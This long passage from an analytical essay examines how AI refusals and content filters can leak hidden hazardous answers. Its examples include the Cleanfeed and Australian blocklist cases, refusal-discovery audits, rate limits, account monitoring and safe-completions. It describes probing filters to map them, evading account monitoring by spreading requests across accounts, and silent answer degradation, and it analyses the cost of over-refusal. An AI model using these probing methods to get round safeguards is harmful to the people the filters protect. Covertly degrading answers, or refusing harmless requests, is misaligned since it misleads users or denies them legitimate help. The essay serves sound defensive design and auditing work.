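Dasgupta (2004) proved in *Analysis of a greedy active learning strategy* that this shortcut needs a rule with the right structure. If a filter blocks exactly one of 1,024 unordered items, a pass rules out only the item tested. Finding the blocked item takes about 512 tests on average and 1,023 at worst. Even a simple rule can be this hard to find. Dasgupta's example is a straight line that divides points on a circle into two groups. If the line cuts off a single point, or none, a learner may have to test every point to be sure. But if every possible division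 is equally likely, the average number of tests again grows only with the logarithm of the number of points, because most lines cut off a large group that is easy to find.

A language filter is harder to map than a threshold. Requests have no natural order, so there is no middle one to test, and people can word a request in endless ways. The filter can also give different answers to the same request. If each of the ten answers in the threshold search had a 5 percent chance of being wrong, all ten would be right only about 60 percent of the time. If the errors were independent, asking each question three times and taking the majority answer would raise this to 93 percent, but it would take thirty questions.

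Real models can be much less consistent than that near the boundary, and it isn't always clear what counts as a refusal. When Larsen used a different language model to judge Llama 3.1 8B's responses, the share of prompts on which the decision changed fell from 32 to 27.3 percent. Older models' refusals are easier to recognise than those of newer models, which vary in wording and often include a reason. Li and colleagues found that 72 percent of GPT-4o's refusals without a reason were identical, so a search for one sentence would catch most of them.

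### The web filter that revealed its list

In June 2004 BT, one of Britain's largest internet providers, introduced a filter known as Cleanfeed. It blocked child abuse images on a list kept by the Internet Watch Foundation (IWF), which runs a British hotline for reporting illegal material. BT wanted to stop its customers from reaching the images by accident or on purpose.

Cleanfeed worked in two stages. The first picked out traffic to internet addresses that hosted something on the blocklist and sent it to the second, which checked the exact page and returned a "page unavailable" message if the page was listed. Checking exact pages made the filter precise, and it was cheap to run because only a small share of traffic needed that check. The second stage apparently stored the list in scrambled form so that nobody could read it on the server.

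Richard Clayton, in *Failures in a Hybrid Content Blocking System* (2005), showed that a customer could detect from outside which IP addresses Cleanfeed's first stage treated differently. In a test of 256 addresses at one hosting company, Clayton found 17 that Cleanfeed had singled out and linked nine of them to 91 named websites. Clayton didn't open any of the sites, because viewing illegal images would have been a serious crime. Several sites can share an address, so some of the 91 may not have been on Cleanfeed's blocklist.

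A filter built to keep people away from illegal images could therefore help them find those images. Such sites often have misleading names, but the filter's behaviour pointed to addresses where the IWF had already confirmed illegal material. Clayton concluded that this ran counter to the system's policy aims. Cleanfeed still protected customers who might have come across the images by accident. The Register (2006) reported that the IWF's head, Robbins, dismissed the research as an "academic paper" and said it would take a lot of work.

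Clayton considered several fixes. BT could have sent all web traffic through the same equipment before the first stage, which would have hidden the difference in treatment, but this was expensive and BT was removing such equipment from its network. It could have sent harmless addresses to the second stage as decoys, but the second stage would then have had more traffic to check. It could also have blocked sites only some of the time, but Clayton thought it "rather perverse" to defend a filter by making it fail. The easiest solution was to look for scanning in the logs and disconnect the customer responsible.

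Another British company, Brightview, soon announced that it had fixed the same weakness in its own filter, but Clayton found that a slightly different test still worked. He thought designers could make this kind of mapping harder but couldn't rule it out.

### Finding out what a model won't discuss

Researchers also map refusals to hold AI developers to account. A deleted social media post leaves a gap that others can find and count, but Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026) point out in *What a Model Refuses, a State Fears* that only the user who receives a refusal sees it. Unless somebody collects refusals systematically, the public can't tell what a model withholds.

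*Discovering Forbidden Topics in Language Models* (Rager, Wendler and colleagues, 2025) calls this task refusal discovery and defines it as identifying every topic that a model refuses to discuss. The paper's program collects candidate topics, then tests each one with six requests for help. It counts a topic as refused if the model declines at least half of them.

The researchers first tested the program on Tulu-3-8B, a model whose developers have published its safety training data. The data cover 36 topics, so the researchers could check what the program missed. With 1,000 prompts, the program found 30 topics according to the paper's breakdown by category, although the abstract gives 31. Asking the model what it wouldn't discuss found 28, with fewer prompts. Both methods found every topic in categories such as privacy and misinformation, but missed some that few people would think to look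 for, such as requests for the model to share a dream.

The program did better on DeepSeek-R1-70B, a version of Meta's Llama model retrained by the Chinese company DeepSeek. It found refusals on subjects sensitive to the Chinese Communist Party, including protests and human rights. Asking the model directly hadn't revealed these refusals. The models in the study gave similar refusals on illegal activities but differed sharply on politics.

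It also uncovered a fault that the developer had missed. Perplexity had retrained DeepSeek's model to remove the political censorship, and the retrained model had passed a fixed set of test questions. Rager and colleagues found no political refusals in the full version either, but a compressed version, which needs less memory, refused to discuss ten groups of politically sensitive topics. An engineer confirmed that Perplexity's public service was running the compressed version. The company fixed the problem by April 2025.

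A list of refused topics doesn't show why a model refuses them. Developers may have trained it to do so, or it may have extended a rule in ways nobody intended. Liu and colleagues addressed part of this problem by changing one detail of a request at a time. Of the ten models tested, those developed in China were substantially more likely to refuse a political request when it concerned China than when the same request concerned a foreign or fictional country. Their refusals also depended more on whether a request would help people organise than on whether it opposed the government, and they even refused some requests to organise peaceful support for the government. This pattern matches earlier research on Chinese censorship, but it doesn't show whether regulation, training data or the developers' choices produced it.

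### Watching a filter change

A single audit goes out of date when the developer changes the model. For *Longitudinal Monitoring of LLM Content Moderation of Social Issues* (2025), Dai, Lurie and colleagues built AI Watchman, a system that runs the same tests every two weeks. It asks models to repeat the text of 3,121 Wikipedia pages on 421 social issues and records which requests they refuse. Because Wikipedia's style is neutral, a refusal is more likely to reflect the subject than the wording.

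Refusals were rare overall. In September 2025, GPT-5 refused 1.2 percent of the pages and GPT-4.1 refused 3.9 percent. DeepSeek refused 2.5 percent in English and 2.7 percent in Chinese, but about 31 percent of the pages on subjects sensitive in China.

Some refusal rates rose sharply without an announcement. Between 18 August and 1 September 2025, GPT-4.1's refusal rate for pages on Israel's global image rose from 20 to 60 percent. In early September, while Texas was debating a bill against abortion medication, GPT-5's rate for pages on abortion rose from zero to 20 percent. These jumps involve few pages, and the rise for abortion came from two, "History of abortion" and "Medical abortion".

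Dai and colleagues therefore repeated some requests 100 times with GPT-4.1, whose refusals of abortion pages had also risen. It refused "History of abortion" every time and never refused "Skilled worker", an unrelated page. It refused "Anti-abortion movements" 75 times, although it had accepted that page in the regular tests. These results make it likely that GPT-4.1's behaviour really changed, but they can't show whether the change was connected to events in Texas.

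The reasons models give for refusing are a poor guide to the rule. GPT-4.1 cited the length of the text in about 70 percent of its refusals. It gave that reason for a page on the persecution of Uyghurs in China, yet it repeated longer pages more than 380 times. Models sometimes fail to comply without visibly refusing. When Dai and colleagues asked DeepSeek to repeat a text about Taiwan, it replied with a different text describing Taiwan as an "inalienable part of China". A user who hadn't seen the original might not have noticed the substitution.

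Regular audits are also expensive. Running the tests every week for a year would cost between $11,180 and $14,300, and repeating each request enough times to measure random variation could multiply that by 100.

### Limiting attempts

Block decisions help attackers too, because they show which attempts fail. Developers can respond by limiting how many decisions each user sees.

A limit on all requests slows every kind of mapping, but it also affects anyone who uses the system heavily. With a limit of 100 requests a day, one round of AI Watchman's tests on a single model would take a month. Most honest users would rarely reach a limit on blocked requests alone, but its effect on mapping depends on the filter. In the threshold search, about half of the ten tests are blocked. The limit would hardly slow the search for one blocked item among 1,024, because only the test that finds the item is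 blocked.

According to *Safety checks*, OpenAI's guide for developers who build on its models, the company classifies requests to GPT-5 by risk. An organisation that repeatedly sends high-risk requests receives an error and a warning e-mail. If the requests continue, usually for more than seven days, the organisation loses access to the model. The warning gives an honest company time to find out which of its customers caused the problem, but someone probing the filter can use that time to keep probing.

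### Monitoring accounts

Monitoring by account can tell a curious user from someone working through a list, which a filter that judges each request separately can't do. OpenAI's *Our commitment to community safety* describes automated systems that analyse users' content and behaviour for signs of policy violations. Anthropic's *EU Digital Services Act Transparency Report* (2026) also describes proactive detection and action against accounts.

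When people use a model through another company's app, the model's developer may see only that company's account. OpenAI therefore recommends, but does not require, that app makers send a stable, anonymised identifier for each user, so that it can block one person without cutting off everyone else on the app.

Monitoring also reduces users' privacy, and giving them more privacy can make the filter easier to map. OpenAI's *Cybersecurity checks* explains that OpenAI adds checks on individual requests for organisations with an arrangement called Zero Data Retention, and that a suspicious request may produce an immediate error. The customer then learns the filter's decision on that request, whereas a check on accumulated activity reveals only that some earlier requests looked suspicious.

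People can avoid monitoring by spreading their requests across several accounts or companies. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI*, a threat report from February 2026, says that malicious users may use different AI models at different stages of their work. Each company then sees only part of the activity, although sharing reports can help others recognise it.

### Delays and uniform replies

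OpenAI may also delay a response while it runs further checks on a user who might be violating its policies. If the response fails the checks, the user sees none of it. The delay also slows repeated attempts, but it can be a side channel. If only suspected users have to wait, they can infer from a delay that they are under suspicion. Delaying everyone equally would prevent this but would slow the service for everyone.

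A filter that words every refusal the same way hides the reason for a block. To hide the block itself, it has to pool blocks with ordinary faults, as Cleanfeed attempted with its "page unavailable" message. Honest users then can't tell a block from a fault, so they may waste time on a request that will never succeed, and they can't appeal against a decision they don't know about. The Norwegian provider Telenor took the opposite approach with a filter it introduced in 2004, which Clayton describes as showing a page with information about the filter and a link to the police unit behind it.

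Models that reply with a harmless summary instead of a refusal create a similar problem. Dai and colleagues warn that these silent refusals make it harder for users to tell when a system is limiting their access to information.

A middle course is to tell users that they were blocked and under which general policy, without identifying the words or details that triggered the block. OpenAI's cybersecurity checks do this by returning the error code "cyber_policy". A security researcher who receives it knows what kind of problem to raise with the company. Someone mapping the filter can still use the code to confirm each block, so this approach works best with limits and monitoring.

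### Bans, appeals and trusted users

Cutting off repeat offenders, as Clayton suggested for Cleanfeed, makes each further attempt harder. A mistaken block does more harm if the company can't reverse it. OpenAI's general safety checks block a user's identifier for a high-confidence violation, and the company states that it "cannot currently unblock an individual identifier". These blocks currently apply to suspicious activity in biology and chemistry. The cybersecurity checks only suspend access for seven days, and users can ask for it back sooner. OpenAI acknowledges that these checks sometimes flag legitimate security work.

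Figures on appeals give only a rough idea of how often bans are mistaken. Anthropic (2025) reported banning 690,000 accounts in the first half of 2025 and receiving 35,000 appeals. For the second half, Anthropic reported 52,000 appeals and 1,700 reversals, or about 3 percent of appeals. The low rate may mean that most bans were correct, or that reviewers seldom change a decision. It also excludes users who didn't appeal. The figures cover every kind of violation, so they don't show how many people lost their accounts for probing a filter.

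Developers can spare some honest users from being blocked by checking who they are in advance. OpenAI has special access programmes for biologists and for people who defend computer systems, and approved users face fewer blocks. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) announced that a group of testers would get the model's most advanced cybersecurity capabilities first, followed by members of one of these programmes. People without an employer or institution to vouch for them may find it harder to qualify.

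Auditors are especially likely to set off defences against probing because, like attackers, they send thousands of requests and study the blocked ones. At the rates Dai and colleagues measured, one round of AI Watchman's tests produces about 37 refusals from GPT-5 and 122 from GPT-4.1. A developer could exempt auditors who register with it, but would then be choosing who may examine its filter.

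## Can an AI system refuse without regard to the hidden answer?

Limits and monitoring reduce the number of refusals an outsider can collect. A developer can also try to make each refusal uninformative, as a simulatable auditor does by deciding whether to refuse without looking at the true answer. A language model's refusal would pass the corresponding test if someone who lacks the dangerous knowledge could predict it from the request, the conversation so far and the published policy. Kenthapadi and colleagues defined simulatability for databases, so applying it to language models is an inference from their theory.

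A programmer can write an auditor's rules without seeing the private data, but a language model has usually learned from text that contains the sensitive facts. A developer should therefore ask whether the system would refuse the same requests if a different option were the dangerous one. If it would not, its refusals depend on the hidden answer, even if no part of the system looks that answer up. An auditor that estimates the spread of salaries from the private database has the same flaw.

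To pass the test, refusals must be predictable from public information. *I'm Afraid I Can't Do That* (2023) used a set of 10,000 questions to find which phrases in a prompt best predicted whether ChatGPT would comply or refuse. Such predictions don't show that refusals are harmless, because a program that learns from past refusals also learns whatever those refusals leaked.

### What each design looks at

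A topic-based input filter checks each request against a list of topics before the model writes anything. If all sixteen options in the earlier example belong to a listed topic, the filter blocks questions about the fifteen safe options as well as the dangerous one. A questioner who has read the list can predict each block, and any other questioner learns only that the topic is on the list.

Anthropic used this approach for its model Claude Fable 5. According to *Thoughts on Claude Fable’s silent safeguards*, classifiers flagged requests about cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, and distillation (training one model on another's answers). The system sent those requests to a weaker model, Claude Opus 4.8, and told users about the switch. Anthropic had announced the three topics, so users could largely predict when the switch would happen. But Opus 4.8 still had to answer or refuse, and if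 it refused only the dangerous option, its refusal would reveal which option that was.

An input filter can also leak information about the hidden answer if its developer trains it on hazardous examples. Suppose the people who chose the examples knew which option works, and most of the examples name that dangerous option. The filter learns to block the name, so its refusals reflect what those people knew even though the filter never checks an answer. If it blocks 95 percent of questions about the dangerous option and 5 percent of questions about any other, one block raises the chance that the option in the question is the dangerous one from 6.25 to 56 percent. The developer can prevent this by giving all the options within a topic the same label.

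An output filter checks the answer after the model has drafted it, much as the simple online auditor computed the true answer before deciding whether to release it. Suppose a user asks about each of sixteen options in turn, and the model drafts a short "no" for fifteen and a detailed "yes" for one. If the filter releases every "no" and blocks the "yes", the user can infer the blocked answer.

This filter leaks less if the drafts are similar. If the model describes all sixteen options in equal detail and the filter blocks anything that detailed, it blocks all sixteen drafts. The developer could also make the filter consider every possible answer to a question and block the question if any would be harmful. The censors for yes-or-no questions became safe in the same way. The filter's decision would then no longer depend on the draft, so the filter could run before the model writes anything.

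Some chatbots display an answer while the model is still writing it, and a filter may cut the text off. ChatGPT did something similar when it started an answer about "David Mayer" and then erased it. The user sees everything before the cut, and the position of the cut shows where the sensitive part begins. Suppose a model discusses the sixteen options in alphabetical order, and the filter stops it at the eleventh. If only the dangerous option triggers the filter, the user can identify it from a single reply. Blocking the whole reply would reveal nothing about which option it was, but the user would have to wait for the filter to check the full text.

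Refusals that come from the model's own judgment are harder to analyse, because a model has no separate step for looking up the answer. *Broken Symmetry in LLM Refusal* (2026) compared matched cases in which a model either gave or withheld an answer. Even when the model refused, a simple linear method could recover the correct answer from its internal activity. The answer could therefore have influenced the decision to refuse, but this doesn't prove that it did.

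Other evidence shows that wording alone can determine whether a model refuses. In *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions*, Yuan, Sriskandarajah and colleagues (2025) gave OpenAI's o3 two requests for the same technical details about setting off fireworks from a distance. The model fully answered the neutral request and refused the one that sounded more suspicious. The hidden answer was the same, so it can't explain the difference. The refusal revealed nothing about the details, but it didn't protect them either, because o3 gave them in its other reply.

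Some models also reason in hidden text before they reply. OpenAI (2025) said it hides this text partly because it may discuss answers that would break the company's rules. If a model works out the answer in this text before deciding whether to refuse, its refusals can leak as much information as an output filter's.

| Design | What the decision depends on | What a refusal can reveal |
|---|---|---|
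| Input filter on whole topics | The request and the list of topics | That the topic is on the list |
| Input filter trained on hazardous examples | The request and the choice of examples | Which option the developer considered dangerous |
| Output filter | The drafted answer | What the answer would have been |
| The model's own judgment | The request and possibly the model's knowledge | Anything from nothing to the answer |
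| Stream cut off midway | The text written so far | Where the sensitive part begins |

A developer can combine these designs, for example by putting a topic filter in front of an output filter. The topic filter then has to block every request for which the output filter's decision would depend on the dangerous fact.

### Predicting refusals from a published policy

A topic filter passes the test only if outsiders know the topics. OpenAI publishes its rules in the Model Spec, and its *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) says that AI needs "a clear public framework" for its behaviour. But the October 2025 version of the Spec warned that the public text "may not include every detail" and that OpenAI can add instructions to a conversation without the app developer's knowledge.

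OpenAI revised the Spec in October 2026. *OpenAI rewrites its AI rulebook around five core values* (Constantin, 2026) reports the company's admission that its models "do not yet fully reflect" the new version. A user who gets an unexpected refusal therefore can't tell whether it comes from an unpublished rule, a fault in training or the hidden answer. This uncertainty makes the refusal weaker evidence about the answer, but a developer who follows Kerckhoffs's principle shouldn't rely on the uncertainty to keep the answer hidden.

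The revision organises the Spec around five values. One is harm minimization, and the others are care, human agency, honesty and transparency, and faithfulness to what people intend. In *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*, OpenAI says models need to "exercise good judgment in situations their instructions don't explicitly address". Judgment is harder to predict than a rule, and the 2025 version had argued for specific default instructions because working everything out from general principles "makes model behavior less predictable for people".

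The change may make little difference for the most dangerous subjects. *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec* (Mowshowitz, 2026) compares the two versions and finds the "red line" principles unchanged. One of them prohibits helping to create cyber, biological or nuclear weapons, so a user can predict a refusal from the subject of the request.

Harm minimization is less predictable. Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026) describes it as respecting firm safety boundaries and considering the foreseeable consequences of a model's actions. Those consequences can depend on whether an answer is correct. If a model refuses because a method would work, and answers when it wouldn't, it reveals which methods work.

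### Partial help as a policy

In August 2025 OpenAI introduced "safe-completions" with GPT-5. Its earlier models learned to either comply or refuse, depending mainly on what the user seemed to intend. The new method focuses on the model's output instead. If a full answer would be too dangerous, the model should give a general overview, or else refuse politely, explain why, and suggest alternatives.

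Yuan and colleagues describe two stages of training. In the first, the model learns from examples in which another model consults the safety policy before answering. In the second, it writes its own replies, and two automated graders give each one a score from 0 to 1, with h for helpfulness and s for safety. The reward is

r = h × s.

Suppose a fully detailed reply scores 1 for helpfulness but 0 for safety, so its reward is 0. A bare refusal is perfectly safe but scores only 0.1 for helpfulness, so its reward is 0.1. A safe overview that scores 0.6 for helpfulness gets a reward of 0.6, so the model learns to prefer it.

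OpenAI also changed its policy on illegal activity. The old test was whether the user wanted advice or instructions, and the new one is whether the reply would make harm materially easier. For example, a model may now describe common methods of car theft in broad terms. If the user states a clear intention to cause harm, the model should still refuse to give information it could otherwise provide. Users can predict that refusal from what they wrote.

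Yuan and colleagues report that GPT-5 Thinking gave safe replies more often than o3 on about 9,000 safety-related prompts from ChatGPT users. Its share of safe replies was 9 percentage points higher on prompts that could serve either harmless or harmful purposes, and 10 points higher on malicious prompts. On a separate set of 620 prompts about biological risks, 14.7 percent of GPT-5 Thinking's unsafe replies posed a moderate or high risk of harm, compared with 42.7 percent of o3's.

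GPT-5 and o3 differ in more than safety training, so Yuan and colleagues also trained two smaller models that differed only in that respect. Human reviewers rated 90 percent of the safe-completion model's replies as safe, against 87 percent for the model trained to refuse. The reviewers found the safe-completion model more helpful in 53 percent of comparisons and less helpful in 30 percent. An automated grader also rated it more helpful, and on malicious prompts the gap was more than one point on a four-point scale. Part of that gain comes from the scale, which gives a bare refusal the lowest score and a refusal with safety advice a higher one.

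The graders score each reply separately, so the reward doesn't measure what a user can learn by comparing replies. Suppose a model earns 1 for each full answer about the fifteen harmless options and 0.6 for an overview of the dangerous one, a total of 15.6. If it gives an overview of each of the sixteen, it earns only 9.6, so the training favours the pattern that identifies the dangerous option.

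Safe-completions are worse in this respect because they shift the basis for the decision from the question to the answer. The improvement in safety probably matters more for most users, since a detailed harmful answer helps anyone who reads it, while only someone who already has a list of candidates can learn from an omission. A developer could reduce the leak by having the model give the same level of detail about every option within a sensitive topic.

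### Explaining a refusal without marking the sensitive part

Explaining a refusal helps honest users rephrase a request or look for help elsewhere, but it can also show which part of the request is sensitive. If someone asks about an eight-step process, the reply "I can't help with this subject" reveals nothing beyond the refusal itself, but "I can't help because of step six" identifies the sensitive step.

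GPT-5's reply to the fireworks request lists the specifications it won't provide. This reveals little, because the user had already named all of them. If the reply had added one the user hadn't thought of, it would have given the user a hint. A safe explanation of a refusal therefore uses only the user's own words and the published policy.

Developers can change the wording of refusals without changing which requests the model refuses. *ALTSTEER* (2026) aims to do this by adjusting the model's internal activity as it writes, so that its refusals include explanations and constructive alternatives. Users learn nothing new about the hidden answer if the alternatives follow from the topic alone, but a substitute that the model suggests only for the dangerous option identifies that option.

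Uniform refusals avoid these mistakes, but they don't tell honest users why their requests were refused. They also can't hide a decision that depends on the answer, as the identical errors for ChatGPT's blocked names showed.

### May a model hide that it is declining?

A developer could go further and disguise the refusal as a poor answer. This resembles what a lying censor does, and it conflicts with the published principles of both OpenAI and Anthropic.

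Anthropic's *Claude's Constitution* (2026), which describes how the company wants its Claude models to behave, allows Claude to decline without giving its reasons, but Claude should be open about not helping. If it does only part of a task, it should make clear any ways in which it is falling short and avoid "deceptively sandbagging", which means secretly giving a worse answer. A uniform refusal and an overview that tells the user something is missing both satisfy this rule.

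OpenAI's principles give users a stronger claim to an explanation. In the October 2025 Spec, OpenAI promises ChatGPT users "transparency into the important rules and reasons" behind its models' behaviour. This is one of the red-line principles, which Mowshowitz found unchanged in 2026. OpenAI can keep the promise by publishing general rules, without explaining every refusal in detail.

Honesty rules for a model don't automatically cover the software around it. Forethought's *Notes on Inference Integrity* reports that the system card for Claude Fable 5, which covers the model's abilities and safeguards, described a further restriction under which the system would silently make the model's answers worse if a classifier detected certain development work. Forethought argues that this plausibly violated the constitution's commitment, although the training had aimed at the honest behaviour.

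Silent degradation makes it harder to work out what triggers a filter, but anyone who has read the system card has reason to suspect that a poor answer was deliberately degraded, even when it wasn't. The visible switch to Opus 4.8 for the other topics avoided that problem, but it showed users exactly when the filter acted.

### The price in harmless questions

If a model can't pretend to help, the main way left to hide the dangerous option is to refuse harmless options in the same way, which is called over-refusal. The table shows the trade-off between hiding the dangerous option and over-refusal for the sixteen options, assuming the model refuses the dangerous one 90 percent of the time.

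| Refusal rate on harmless options | Harmless options refused, on average | Chance that a refused option is the dangerous one |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 1.5 of 15 | 37.5% |
| 30% | 4.5 of 15 | 17% |
| 50% | 7.5 of 15 | 11% |
| 90% | 13.5 of 15 | 6.25% |

The first three extra refusals more than halve the chance that a refused option is the dangerous one. Going from 50 to 90 percent takes six more refusals but lowers the chance by less than 5 percentage points. The model must also refuse the same harmless options every time, because a questioner could otherwise identify random refusals by asking again.

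In the 2026 biology tests by Weidener and colleagues, the strictest model refused at least 84 percent of the harmless prompts and the most permissive refused almost none. Rates from different studies are hard to compare because researchers define refusal differently. *Refuse without Refusal* counts a seemingly helpful reply as a refusal if it withholds the core of what the user asked for. Yuan and colleagues would credit some of the same replies for offering useful alternatives. A developer could therefore appear to reduce over-refusal by replacing bare refusals with overviews, even though a biologist who needs the details still wouldn't get them.

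In Yuan and colleagues' controlled comparison, safe-completions raised helpfulness in biology by about half a point on the four-point scale, with no loss of safety. Some of the prompts were harmless and only sounded dangerous, but an average score doesn't show how often the model refused those. For security work, the evidence is mostly qualitative. OpenAI acknowledges mistaken flags, and a security researcher using Claude Fable 5 could get the weaker model's answer to a harmless question.

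### Verified access for professionals

Access programmes for approved professionals are also a response to over-refusal. OpenAI's *Life Science Research Special Access Program* says that standard safeguards "can create high friction for some researchers". OpenAI offers a less restricted service to selected institutions that have a service agreement with it, after considering factors such as their biosafety and security controls. OpenAI's *Request Trusted Access for Biology Research* invites organisations to apply by describing themselves and their planned use of the models.

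OpenAI has a separate model for this work, GPT‑Rosalind. *Introducing GPT‑Rosalind for life sciences research* (OpenAI, 2026) announced it in April as a research preview, and in September the company opened it to eligible organisations worldwide. *OpenAI launches new AI model for life sciences research* (Axios, 2026) reported that the preview was for selected business customers. These customers had to be working to improve human health, doing legitimate research and maintaining strong security controls.

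Verified access is compatible with the test for refusals because users know whether OpenAI has approved them, so a rule that depends on approval can still be predictable. OpenAI can then refuse to discuss whole topics with the public without cutting off every professional who needs them.

But these biology programmes approve organisations, not individuals, and approval shows only that an organisation met the conditions when it applied. An employee could still misuse the service or pass answers to outsiders.

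Fewer restrictions can also make the remaining refusals more revealing. Suppose the professional version refuses only 1 percent of questions about harmless options, but still refuses 90 percent of those about the dangerous one. A single refusal then raises the chance that the option asked about is the dangerous one from 6.25 to 86 percent. A developer would have to make the remaining refusals cover whole topics too, or accept that approved users can learn the answer from them.

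Developers could also keep the most dangerous knowledge out of the model. Axios reported that more than 100 scientists had called for tighter controls on the sensitive biological data used to train AI systems. A model that never learned which option is dangerous can't reveal it by refusing, but it may also be less useful to the biologists it was built for.

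## Should lists of hazards and blocked items be published?

Outsiders can predict a refusal only if they know the rule behind it, so a developer who wants refusals to reveal nothing has to publish the rule. But the more exactly a rule describes what it forbids, the more it helps someone who is looking for those things. Publishing a rule against questions about biological weapons doesn't help such a person, but if a filter works from a list of particular dangerous items, the developer can't publish its rule without publishing the items.

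In *Information Hazards*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom (2011) defines an information hazard as a risk that arises from the spread, or possible spread, of true information that may cause harm or enable someone to cause it. A blueprint for a nuclear weapon is one example. Bostrom also describes an "attention hazard", in which the facts are already public and the harm comes from pointing them out. Someone who wants to do harm has to search through countless methods for one that works, and a list of the most serious dangers shortens that search.

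### How a list shortens a search

Suppose someone has collected 1,000 options from published sources. Ten of them would work for a harmful purpose, but the sources don't show which ten. A person who tests N options in random order, K of which work, needs (N + 1)/(K + 1) tests on average to find the first that works, or 91 in this case. Now suppose a government publishes a list of 20 forbidden options that includes all ten. Testing only the options on the list reduces the average to about two tests, even though the list contains no instructions and every name on it was already public.

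A longer list reveals less. If the government forbids 500 options, including the ten hazardous ones, the average is about 46 tests. But it also forbids 490 harmless options, which is another form of over-refusal.

Secrecy can draw attention too. Bostrom points out that an enemy who notices someone trying to hide an idea has reason to think it worth pursuing. Public condemnation of a whole class of weapons can have the same effect. *Information Hazards in Biotechnology* (Lewis, Millett and colleagues, 2018) gives two examples. Japan took the ban on biological weapons in the Geneva protocols as a sign that Western powers thought such weapons useful, and went on to develop and use them. Decades later, American concern about bioterrorism prompted Al-Qaeda to start a programme of its own.

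### Four kinds of list

The usage policies of AI companies name only broad subjects. A hostile reader learns nothing from OpenAI's ban on helping to create biological weapons, for example, because everyone already knows such weapons exist.

The US select agent list is more specific. It names the pathogens and toxins that laboratories may hold only if they register with the government. The list has to be public, because laboratories can't obey a rule they haven't seen. Most of the names are notorious, so the list tells a hostile reader little new, but it also shows what the rules leave out. Lewis and colleagues note that the US policy on risky research covered only seven types of experiment on some of the listed agents, and they found it easy to imagine dangerous work outside those limits.

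Hazard benchmarks, which test whether AI models have dangerous knowledge, are more detailed. Li, Pan and colleagues (2024) released 4,157 multiple-choice questions on biology, chemistry and cybersecurity in *The WMDP Benchmark* (short for Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy). *ICCU* (2026) describes a smaller version with 3,668 questions. The WMDP researchers avoided the most hazardous knowledge and wrote questions about its precursors, components and neighbouring subjects. Two additional specialists checked each biology and chemistry question for sensitive content, and lawyers helped check the whole set against export controls.

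Li and colleagues held back 122 biology questions they considered sensitive and used them to test whether the public questions were an adequate substitute. Two models scored about the same on both sets, and their scores on both fell together after the researchers trained them to forget hazardous material. Outsiders can therefore measure this kind of knowledge without seeing the most sensitive questions. The result doesn't show how much either set would help a person, because it compares the models' scores and not the value of the answers.

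Few of the facts in the public questions were new. Many of the biology questions came from open scientific papers, and GPT-4 already answered 82 percent of them correctly. But the benchmark also shows which subjects, out of all of biology, specialists thought an attacker would need. Bostrom calls the risk of giving this kind of help an attention hazard. Li and colleagues took this into account and left some subjects out entirely.

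In return, other researchers got a test they could run themselves. Most earlier tests of this kind were private, so outsiders couldn't compare methods for removing dangerous knowledge. The published results also showed that the researchers' own method lowered one model's score on ordinary virology from 52 to 23 percent, while lowering its score on the hazardous biology questions from 65.5 to 29.3 percent (guessing gives 25 percent).

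A blocklist of specific items helps a hostile reader most, because each entry can lead directly to the forbidden material. Clayton's study of Cleanfeed showed this danger even though BT had never published the list.

| Type of list | What an entry contains | What a hostile reader gains |
|---|---|---|
| AI usage policy | A broad subject | Almost nothing |
| Select agent list | The name of a pathogen or toxin | Mostly familiar names, and the limits of the rules |
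| Hazard benchmark | A question and its answer | Mostly public facts, selected by specialists |
| Web blocklist | An exact address | The material itself, if it is still there |

### The dentist on Australia's blocklist

Australia's communications regulator, the ACMA, kept a secret list of web addresses for use by the makers of optional filtering software. In 2009 the government was testing a plan to make internet providers block the listed sites for everyone. That March, WikiLeaks published a list of about 2,400 addresses. *Australian Internet 'blacklist' prompts concern* (Gelineau, 2009) reports that many were clearly for child abuse material, but that the list also included the sites of a dentist, a dog kennel and a consultant to school canteens.

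The dentist's office learned about its entry from a newspaper reporter. Its manager said that the ACMA then confirmed the entry but gave no reason. More than a year earlier, hackers had briefly redirected the office's website to an adult site. The office had changed its internet provider and had no trouble since, but the entry remained, and nobody at the office had known to ask for its removal.

The government denied that the leaked list was the official one but acknowledged that the two overlapped. The official list had about 1,000 entries on the same date. Electronic Frontiers Australia's *Leaked government blacklist confirms worst fears* suggested that a filter maker had added sites of its own, so an odd entry on the leaked list doesn't prove that the regulator made a mistake. The ACMA told the canteen consultant that her site wasn't on its list, but she had no way to check and didn't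 know what to believe.

The Associated Press (2009) reported that the communications minister, Stephen Conroy, admitted on television that the trials had wrongly blocked a site. According to techpartner.news' *Conroy gaffe defeats purpose of net filter policy*, Conroy had asked the ACMA to go through its entire list again that night. He also said a second leaked list appeared closer to the official one.

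Other surprising entries in the leaked list, such as online poker sites, were deliberate. The ACMA had said that its list consisted largely of child pornography and sexual violence. *Gambling sites on blacklist* (rene, 2009), a post to an Australian mailing list, attributes the poker entries to a law on internet gambling, under which the regulator listed such sites. The list therefore covered more than the material that the government used to justify it.

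Conroy called the leak "grossly irresponsible" because it spread the addresses of abuse material, according to iTnews' *Doubts expressed over ACMA blacklist leak*. That harm was real and irreversible. Electronic Frontiers Australia replied that a leak was bound to happen, since a compulsory filter would require the government to give the list to internet providers nationwide. The regulator had also tried to stop people from finding other countries' lists. The OpenNet Initiative reports that the regulator blocked several WikiLeaks pages because they linked to sites on Denmark's blocklist.

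iTnews (2009) reported that by June the government planned to limit compulsory blocking to material that Australia's classification system bans outright, and was considering a review of the list. The leak may have contributed to these plans, but the filter faced other criticism, including from internet providers who said it would slow browsing.

Finding the errors didn't require publishing every address. Independent reviewers with confidential access to the list could have found the dentist's site, and the regulator could have told owners when it listed their sites. Owners already know their sites' addresses, so a notice reveals only the decision to block. A regulator could make an exception for criminal sites, whose operators should not be notified.

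### The solar cells on the patent list

The US government also uses a secret list of technologies to decide which patent applications to examine for military or other security risks. Under the Invention Secrecy Act, an agency can have a patent application kept secret if it believes disclosure would harm national security. The Federation of American Scientists reports that the government refused a Freedom of Information Act request for the current list, but that the researcher Michael Ravnitzky obtained the 1971 version.

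Most of the technologies on the old list were closely related to military uses, but it also called for a review of solar generators that were more than 20 percent efficient, a figure many ordinary rooftop panels now exceed. This entry shows that the review reached well into civilian technology, which the public couldn't have known from the law's general wording. It doesn't show that officials suppressed any particular solar cell, because an entry meant only that they would review an application.

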